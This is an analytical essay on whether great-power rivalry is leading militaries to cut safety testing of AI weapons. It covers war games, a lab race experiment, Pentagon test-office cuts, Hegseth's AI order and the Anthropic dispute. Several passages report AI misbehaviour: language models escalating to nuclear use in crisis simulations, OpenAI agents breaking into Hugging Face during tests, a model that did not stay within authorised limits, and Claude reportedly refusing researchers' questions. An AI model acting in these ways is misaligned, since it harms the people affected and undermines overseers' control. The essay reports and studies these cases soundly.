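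How far the objection holds depends on what "safety" means. Better target recognition usually helps a weapon's owner, but other precautions reduce performance. Permissive action links, which prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code, make an unauthorised launch less likely but could delay an authorised one. President Eisenhower faced the same choice when he allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew this made an accidental war more likely but wanted them to be able to act if communications failed. For an AI weapon, the closest equivalent is requiring a person to approve each shot. Even if the software is very reliable, removing that person makes the weapon faster and lets it work when communications are jammed.

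An owner also has to know that its weapon is faulty. Armed forces learn this mainly by testing, so a force that skips the tests may not discover the faults until a war. Polaris warheads sat in submarines for years before officials understood how many would fail. The people who set the schedule may also not be the ones harmed by rushing. The Osprey's manager had to meet a funding deadline, while the people aboard bore the risk. A model that treats a state as a single careful decision-maker leaves this out.

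Kempkey and colleagues argue that the pressure to deploy unsafe AI in wartime depends on how steep the trade-off is between safety and performance, and on whether the gains in speed outweigh commanders' preference for reliable, predictable systems. That pressure probably differs between weapons. Soldiers who use a loitering drone every week will quickly find its faults. But software that recommends a response to a missile attack may get its first real test in an actual attack, and its errors could harm both sides. The racing models fit such software much better than they fit the drone.

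The models also assume that victory is worth a great deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that states developing the next fighter jet or tank are unlikely to cut many corners, even against a bitter rival, because coming second does them little harm. Most of the AI weapons that the three powers are known to have bought are closer to a new fighter jet than to a first atomic bomb. To show that the prize might be much larger, Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Putin's remark about the ruler of the world, which is weak evidence. But governments in the models act on the value they put on winning, even if they are wrong about it. If officials believe that an ordinary software purchase will settle the balance of power, they will have a reason to skip tests they would otherwise run.

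## War games and experiments

The racing models predict that rivals will give up some safety to get ahead. Researchers have tested parts of that prediction by putting people, and more recently language models, into simulated races and crises. Race games show how players treat safety while developing a technology, so they are relevant to hurried deployment. Crisis games begin with the weapons already in service, so they can show whether AI makes a confrontation more violent, but not whether anyone skipped tests to deploy it.

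### The "Intelligence Rising" exercises

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise developed largely at Oxford and Cambridge, four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose policies, from treaties to cyberattacks, and decide what their AI researchers will work on before they know what the others are doing. They can keep some of these choices secret. The teams race to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

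Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In almost all of them, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

Ignorance does not explain this, since at least 39 of the games included some players with expert knowledge of AI. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be especially worried about the technology. Teams playing as companies often lectured governments about safety while neglecting it themselves until the last turns.

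Players sometimes paused development before reaching the most advanced systems, and those games often ended better. But in the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would keep its word, and usually at least one cheated.

Quite a few games also escalated, with the side that was behind attacking the leader, for example by hacking its research, to stop it from deploying first. Autonomous weapons came up mainly in bargaining, when American companies agreed to develop them in return for resources or favourable policies. These deals show that players were willing to build such weapons, but are little evidence of how well they would have tested them.

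Several of these results follow partly from the rules. The designers wrote the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments regulated early or invested in foresight, and they made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. This helps explain why the governments usually fell behind. Teams may also have refused to delay partly because the game was about to end. They often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn and, unlike real governments, had no time left to benefit from waiting.

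The evidence also comes largely from the recollections of three people, who helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and then wrote the paper. They had filled in the standard written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases, and also report that players, who came mostly from the United States and Europe, were more comfortable playing Western roles than Chinese ones. Their observation that the Chinese team tended to take safety seriously is therefore evidence only of how Western players imagine the Chinese government would act.

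The exercises are weak evidence about how often governments would rush, but they make it harder to argue that officials will be careful simply because they understand the risks.

### Choosing between safe and unsafe development

Laboratory experiments allow more control, but few simulate a race to develop a risky technology. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, write that direct evidence remains limited. The closest earlier experiment they cite is a patent race from 2002. In experiments on contests in general, people have often taken more risks when the winner takes most of the prize or when their own chances of winning are poor.

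Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level.

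A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The table, calculated from the published payoffs, gives one player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
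|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

Players in the two riskier groups faced a dilemma. A single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize from a cautious rival, but two players who both kept choosing Unsafe would end up much worse off than two cautious players. The 10 per cent group faced hardly any dilemma, because two reckless players did slightly better than two cautious ones. Unsafe choices in that group are therefore not evidence that competition led people to act against their shared interest.

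The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. This may be because, as the table shows, the risk from one Unsafe choice in nine rises only from about 7 to 10 per cent. People's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. People did choose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results.

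The paper's main findings came from exploring the data after the original predictions had failed. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the main analysis, their odds of choosing Unsafe were then about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the model included. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the figure was about 1.3 for a player who had just chosen Safe, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

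The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most complete models. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, being ahead was, if anything, associated with more Unsafe choices.

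Every participant had a rival, and no comparison group developed the same technology alone, so the experiment cannot show how much competition itself contributed. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game models a faulty drone better than a disaster that harms everyone.

The finding that participants copied their rivals is the one most likely to matter for armed forces, because a trust dilemma would produce that behaviour. But participants could see exactly what their rival had chosen, how far it had advanced and how much risk it had taken. Governments rarely know how thoroughly a rival tests its weapons, so they would be copying what they suspect the rival is doing. Participants also decided alone and for small stakes, whereas a defence ministry has engineers, lawyers and test ranges.

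### Machine speed in a crisis

In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The report describes a war game set in a future crisis in Northeast Asia. The players commanded both crewed and autonomous forces and could decide how much the machines could do without human control.

In one exploratory war game, some players gave their machines more autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. This result supports the fear of escalation at machine speed, but it comes from a single game, and another group might have chosen slower settings. A real opponent might also miss the signal, since a change in software settings is invisible from outside.

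Automation may also appeal to governments because it makes a threat more believable. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because they left less to human control. If leaders believe this, they have a reason to automate besides winning the race. However, the surveys measured how people perceive such threats, and no government has had to face the consequences.

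In the 2024 study *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave more than 100 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China in which American forces had AI-enabled weapons. They then asked language models to respond as such teams would. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was worded. The study also found considerable agreement between the models and the experts on broad strategy, which Payne's summary omits.

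The models were also poor substitutes for the experts because their decisions did not change significantly when the researchers told them that their players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A ministry that used a model to rehearse a crisis could mistake one narrow pattern of behaviour for the range of what real leaders might do. The study is better evidence of that danger than of how a war would start, because the experts knew that no one would die.

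### Language models in simulated conflicts

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, is an early and much-cited study of language models as national leaders. Five models ran simulated countries that could negotiate, trade, arm or attack. All five escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. They also tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

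This is the only language-model study here in which an arms race developed during play, but it measured how many weapons the simulated countries acquired, not how well they were tested. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, so the study is useful mainly as historical evidence that the problem existed before armed forces began using chatbots widely.

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, used newer models and longer crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21.

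On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a smaller one aimed at a military target. The table shows how far each model escalated in the 14 games it played.

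| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes outcomes that the models did not choose. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which Payne's program then made more violent. The program did this at random to some nuclear-level moves, to imitate accidents and misunderstandings. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only a quarter of the time.

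The scoring encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much more once someone had used a nuclear weapon. Civilian deaths did not count in deciding the winner. In one game, Claude correctly wrote that its gains had brought it near "total victory".

The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, an enemy nuclear strike was imminent, and the prompt stated that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would mean the end of the model's government, and "all options must be considered". In a third, backing down would mean losing allies. A model that refused to make concessions may have been following the scenario it was given.

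The models responded differently to the same prompts, so the wording does not fully explain their behavior. In the scenario about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond hints about nuclear weapons, even though one was slowly losing territory. When Claude and Gemini played the same scenario, one side went as far as threatening the other's cities.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it typically went no further than moving tactical weapons forward as a warning, but with a deadline it typically went at least as far as threatening major cities. Payne concludes that a model can seem restrained in one setting and become dangerous in another. But he did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and the scenarios with deadlines included the two most alarming stories. The greater aggression could therefore be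 due to the deadline, the story or both, as he partly acknowledges.

The 95 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often AI would lead a real country to use nuclear weapons. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more useful because it shows what hurried tests could miss. An armed force that tested an advisory model only in calm, open-ended exercises might approve it without seeing how it behaves when time is short. The experiment gives no evidence that any government has hurried its tests.

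### From players to governments

All these studies are small for the questions people want them to answer. About 170 pairs of players took part in the laboratory race, enough to detect a large effect but not to establish a subtle one. Payne's 21 games are spread over seven scenarios and three models, so some of his comparisons depend on one or two games. Games with language models are easy to repeat, and an earlier study he wrote with Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions. More repetitions would make the results more precise, but the scenarios would be no more realistic.

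Human players also know they are playing. They may take risks they would not take with real lives at stake, or act more responsibly than usual because a facilitator is watching. Nobody can tell from the games alone which effect is larger. Leaders in an actual crisis can stall, consult allies or wait for better intelligence, most of which is harder in a game with fixed turns.

Each scenario gives the players a rival from the start. This makes sense in a study of how people behave once they are in a race, but it cannot show that the United States, China and Russia are in one. A scenario that has players compete with "China" for a technology already assumes the race.

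The experiments with language models are further limited because no government is known to let a model decide on war. Payne writes that nobody proposes to give them nuclear decisions. Militaries currently use them, as with Maven, to help officers find and rank targets. A more realistic test would have officers handle the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and measure whether the advice changed their orders.

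Researchers could also test more directly whether rivalry hurries deployment. They could give officials who approve weapons the same file on an imperfect AI system and tell a random half that a rival had just fielded something similar. If that half asked for fewer trials, researchers could attribute the difference to the news about the rival. None of the studies above did this. Their participants competed for points, a fictional technology or territory on a made-up map, and none had to approve a real weapon.

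## Whether competition has already reduced safety testing

No publicly known case shows an armed force shortening the trials of a particular AI weapon because it feared a rival. In 2025 the Pentagon cut the civilian posts in its main weapons-testing watchdog by two-thirds, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed testing among the obstacles to adopting AI quickly. Both moves seem to fit what the racing models predict, but some of the American changes have better explanations than competition.

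### How an armed force tests an AI weapon

Suppose an army wants a drone that recognises and attacks tanks. Testers first agree on what the drone must do, under what conditions, and how often it may mistake a lorry for a tank. The developers then run the recognition software on pictures it wasn't trained on, because a program can do well on familiar pictures and badly on new ones. Next, the software flies thousands of simulated missions in different weather and terrain.

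The trials then move to a test range. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the American watchdog group POGO, lists three kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers check that the weapon meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in conditions as close to combat as possible, ideally against a team that jams its radio and disguises the targets. Live-fire testing uses real munitions to measure the damage the weapon does and, if it carries a crew, how well it protects them. Officials then decide whether to field the weapon, and testers should repeat at least some of the trials whenever its software changes.

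A missile also contains software, but engineers can predict most of its behaviour from physics. If a rocket motor works at −20°C and at 40°C, they have good reason to expect it to work at 10°C. They have no such assurance that learned software will work in conditions they haven't tested, as Maven's trouble with snow showed, and they cannot look for gaps by inspecting the rule it uses to recognise a tank.

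Testers of learned software therefore depend more heavily on the number of trials. If a drone attacks the wrong target with probability p on each mission, the chance that it completes n missions without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 in 100, testers need about 300 missions without a mistake. For 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000. The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials, so if forest, desert, snow and city each need separate testing, meeting the 1 in 1,000 standard in all four takes about 12,000 missions.

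Simulation makes testing on this scale practical, but a simulated forest contains only the conditions its designers thought of. An enemy will look for others, for instance by covering its vehicles in patterns that confuse the software. Updates require more testing, because retraining a program to cope with snow may make it worse in the desert. A force that wants a new version every month has to automate its tests, run fewer of them, or accept more uncertainty.

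GAO auditors compared Pentagon-wide testing policies with leading product-development practices, such as involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' comments throughout. The policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment included some of these practices, but the policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely left them out. Because this weakness affects the rules for weapons of all kinds, it is little evidence of an AI race.

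### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It is partly meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. In a letter to Hegseth, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive is meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate only within a set area, let people stop them, and resist enemy manipulation. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

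President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due by 3 September and was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update since.

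Trump justified moving faster by saying that bureaucracy under previous administrations had slowed the adoption of AI, and that competitors were deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum contains no evidence for the claim about competitors.

In the memorandum, Trump told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test and validate their AI systems rigorously. He gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and 90 days to draw up a plan that should include a test range for AI, if money is available. If those projects go ahead, American testing could improve.

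Gallego feared the opposite. In a letter a week after the order, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working to prevent civilian harm. He also pointed out that the United States could lose its bases in an allied country after an accident there, so an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. By this argument, rivalry is a reason to test more. He was warning about what a rushed update might do, and did not report any shortened trial.

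Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons have become rarer or less strict, because they have no list of past reviews to compare with later ones. In 2023 Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to say which weapons had gone through the process or would do so, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

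### The cuts to the test office

The best public evidence of weaker safeguards concerns the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The armed services run most weapons trials, and for more than forty years this office has overseen their work and reported on whether the weapons perform as they should.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. At the time it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, a defence official told DefenseScoop. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts authorised civilian posts, which may include vacancies, so its starting figure is slightly higher. The totals below are sums of its figures.

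| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained about a quarter of the posts it had lost and was half its former size. The cyber team had almost recovered, but the land warfare team still had only 5 of its 19 posts.

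The office also reduced the number of weapons programmes it oversaw, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. In the three years before that, the total had stayed between 237 and 266, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or ended, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Those decisions are hard to judge, because an understaffed office may be quicker to conclude that a programme doesn't need oversight.

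Even with the shorter list, each person had more work. The office had about three programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts, almost six in June 2025 and nearly four with its January 2026 staff. These averages include administrators, so the officers who follow individual programmes each had more.

Those officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Military Times mentions gaps in knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Testers of autonomous drones need that knowledge. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

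GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the depth and breadth of oversight. The officers feared that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require the office to oversee that route and classified programmes. If secret AI weapons exist, they could be among the weapons that receive the least independent scrutiny.

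The GAO audit is strong evidence that independent oversight shrank, but it does not show whether the services skipped any tests. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented" faults, but Military Times notes that GAO identified this as a risk and did not confirm any cases. The audit also covers weapons in general and gives no separate figure for those that use AI.

Hegseth cited redundancy and cost more than foreign rivals as his reasons for the change. He wrote that redundant functions were affecting the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best weapons quickly, and he linked the change to an "America First" defence strategy, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also said it would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).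 The cuts came during a wider reduction of the federal workforce. Worry about China may have made speed more attractive to him, but cost-cutting and dislike of bureaucracy explain the decision well enough without it.

### The order of January 2026

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is much closer to what the racing models describe. In this order, the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Pentagon, set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

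In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and in an office memorandum it could also mean agreement among departments. Under either meaning, he was telling officials to accept more risk to move faster.

He named "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to remove, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring, and told officials to judge risks as if the country were at war. A monthly Barrier Removal Board gained the power to waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech that month, he again included testing among the barriers and said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

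The board cannot waive tests that Congress requires, such as the operational trials that major programmes must complete before full production. Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, so in principle the board could waive parts of it. There seems to be no public list of what it has waived. Such a list would be among the most useful evidence on whether haste has reduced testing, especially if it gave the reason for each decision.

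Hegseth also set deadlines that could reduce the time for testing even without a waiver. He wanted the latest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and first demonstrations from seven leading projects within six months. One project covers AI agents for battle planning, including the steps that lead to a strike. Another is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". A month may be enough to check a model that drafts letters, but it is very little time to check one that recommends targets if each new version needs thousands of trials.

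The measures of success he asked for also favour speed. They include how fast teams deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. He also asked for criteria for "robust experimentation", but the order contains no measure of errors or accidents. Managers who have to report their speed every month may give it more attention than faults, which they aren't asked to count.

Hegseth gives rivalry as a reason, calling the situation an "AI arms race" and saying that speed will decide it. But he does not name China or Russia or cite any particular weapon or decision of theirs, and he says that the United States is ahead. He writes that the pace of American companies drives the race. The 30-day deadline, for example, depends on when companies release a model, not on anything a rival does.

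Motives other than the race are at least as visible. According to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, Hegseth that same month praised Elon Musk's method of questioning every requirement, deleting the bad ones and then accelerating "like hell". He had also cut the test office seven months earlier without relying on an argument about AI. He may sincerely believe in the race, but it looks more like another reason to do what he already wanted. The Lowy article also asserts that states competing for supremacy will neglect safety, but it offers no example.

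Other American changes to safety testing were made for different reasons. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, reproduces a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons that directs officials to reuse earlier test data and not to repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. The memorandum's stated purpose is to protect American forces and airspace. Reusing data can save time without reducing safety if the new conditions match the old ones, but that is harder to establish for machine-learning software than for a gun.

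When Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he said that war was changing faster than the Pentagon's processes. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, points to the cheap drones used in the war in Ukraine. An army that sees a new weapon succeed in combat has reason to want it, whether or not it is in a race with another military.

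The Pentagon has also added checks, which suggests that it has not given up on testing. Rules that took effect on 8 September treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to approve any AI-written change to functions that affect safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. AI-written code must also go through the same or similar security tests as code written by people.

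### The dispute with Anthropic

The January order also required officials to put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days. That requirement conflicted with the terms of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, says the company had reduced 25 pages of restrictions to those two.

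On 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, allowing the Pentagon to bar the company's products from military contracts. In mid-July the Air Force told several large contractors to remove Anthropic products from software used in weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately, though the outcome of the litigation could change that.

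The two court cases had different outcomes. On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority found Anthropic was designated for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy.

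The reversal may be temporary. Steptoe (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, expects the Pentagon to press contractors again to remove the products. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

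The dispute is about who decides how the armed forces may use a model, not how much it is tested. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would apply even to a weapon that had passed every test. The July order could still have affected safety, because contractors would have had only about six weeks to replace software in weapons and test the replacement. That pressure would have come from a dispute between the government and an American company.

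Rivalry with China does not explain the designation well. It was part of Hegseth's case for demanding unrestricted models, but excluding a leading American developer does not obviously help the United States compete. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, kept testing Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software. According to ChinaTechNews, a former senior official compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament", so in this case fear of rivals was a reason to keep the supplier that had insisted on limits.

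### Chinese and Russian testing rules

Almost nothing comparable is public for China or Russia. Neither has an auditor like GAO that publishes staff numbers for test offices, and neither is known to publish detailed rules for testing AI weapons.

China has general rules for testing military equipment. State media announced that new regulations took effect in February 2022, covering technical performance, use in realistic combat conditions, and assessment once troops have the equipment. The announcement did not cover how testers should handle software that learns, or what error rate they would accept. Complaints about testing in the articles Bresnick reviewed suggest that some Chinese specialists want better tests, but do not show whether commanders wait for them.

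Russia normally puts new weapons through state trials before accepting them into service. Anisimov's account of the Uran-9 shows that Russian institutes can find and report serious faults. The Russian military's high readiness ratings for its image software are harder to assess without the trial results. In Ukraine, Russian units also test new drones directly in combat. The need to win that war would explain such haste even if no other country were developing military AI.

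Trump's claim that competitors have little regard for human oversight therefore can't be checked from public documents. The lack of public information also distorts comparisons, since the United States looks like the country cutting corners partly because it publishes audits. China and Russia might be testing more thoroughly, less thoroughly or hardly at all.

### The race as an argument against regulation

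Competition could also weaken safety by loosening civilian law, since armed forces increasingly buy commercial AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He assumes for the sake of argument that national security is what matters, then asks whether deregulation would improve it.

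His examples show how widely people use the argument. Supporters of a ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states warned that the country would lose the race to China without the ban. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry and warned about authoritarian states that use AI for military purposes.

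Abiri thinks the argument depends on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead gained by moving faster will last, but he says the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation, but he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that deregulation makes the country safer, but he expects it to help hostile states spread propaganda, make biological weapons easier to build, and encourage firms to deploy systems that nobody can control.

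His point about short leads is the strongest. If a rival catches up within months, a government that skips a safety measure still faces the danger long after it has lost the advantage. But supporters of speed can use the same figures to argue the opposite, since a country with a small lead has less time for caution. Similar scores on general tests also do not show that two countries' weapons are equally good, because weapons depend on military data, sensors and training as well.

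The argument does not always succeed, as Congress did not enact the ten-year ban despite the warnings about China. Abiri's examples concern civilian rules, and a state law on chatbots would do little to change how an air force tests a drone. The examples show that politicians and companies use the race to oppose regulation, which benefits some of the companies, but they do not show that the race caused a weapon to go untested.

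Anthropic was unusually explicit in linking caution to competition. On 24 February 2026, a week before its designation as a supply chain risk, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous AI. The earlier version pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

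Competition is the stated reason for this change, and it is believable because a company that stops alone may lose customers while others build the same technology. But the competitors are other AI developers, several of them American, and the change could have happened without any military rivalry. The company gave up a promise about future pauses, which is different from cancelling tests.

### Pauses and the need for reliable weapons

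Later in 2026, Anthropic and its main competitor, OpenAI, both paused some of their training. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

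In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, which Reuters covered in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up an early release even though the market was very competitive.

These decisions count against the idea that competitors can never stop. They are weaker evidence that competitors will stop in time, since the August pauses came only after break-ins. Armed forces also face different pressures, because a general who delays a weapon may believe that soldiers will die without it, whereas a company that delays a product loses sales.

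The general does, however, have a strong interest in weapons that work. Even in its case against Anthropic, the government argued from reliability. Steptoe reports that officials cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. The appeals court found that concern reasonable. (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the problems with refusals.)

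The government was worried about a system that does too little. If commanders worry as much about a system that attacks when it should not, their interest in dependable equipment should protect much of the testing that Hegseth's order puts under pressure. The Pentagon has not published the records needed to tell whether it has, such as the board's waivers and the number of trials each AI system completed before troops received it.

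## Studies of the "AI Cold War" idea

The term "cold war" describes how hostile and divided two countries are, so they can be in one even if they test every weapon thoroughly. Commentators have argued since 2018 about whether the term fits the United States and China. A smaller group of researchers has studied who uses the term, who gains from it and whether it makes the rivalry worse.

### A warning that became a label

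In the 2018 essay that made the phrase "AI cold war" popular, Nicholas Thompson, then the editor of Wired, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the United States would harm itself by treating AI as a new cold war. They accepted that China was using AI to tighten control over its people, but wanted the two countries to cooperate on standards for privacy and the ethical use of AI. They also feared that other countries would have to choose a side, in deals "uncomfortably close to the arms and security pacts that defined the Cold War". *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) quotes this line in its review of writing on the subject.

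Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* describes near-daily references to the Cold War during Trump's first term. According to Bryson and Malikova's *Is There an AI Cold War?* (2021), the investor Kai-Fu Lee may also have helped spread the phrase, although he objected to it. He thought AI was more like the spread of electricity than like nuclear weapons.

Later writers often used the phrase without the objection. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal ran the headline *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*. Vision of Humanity's *AI Cold War* applies the term to AI, computer chips, quantum computing and biotechnology.

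### The case that the rivalry is real

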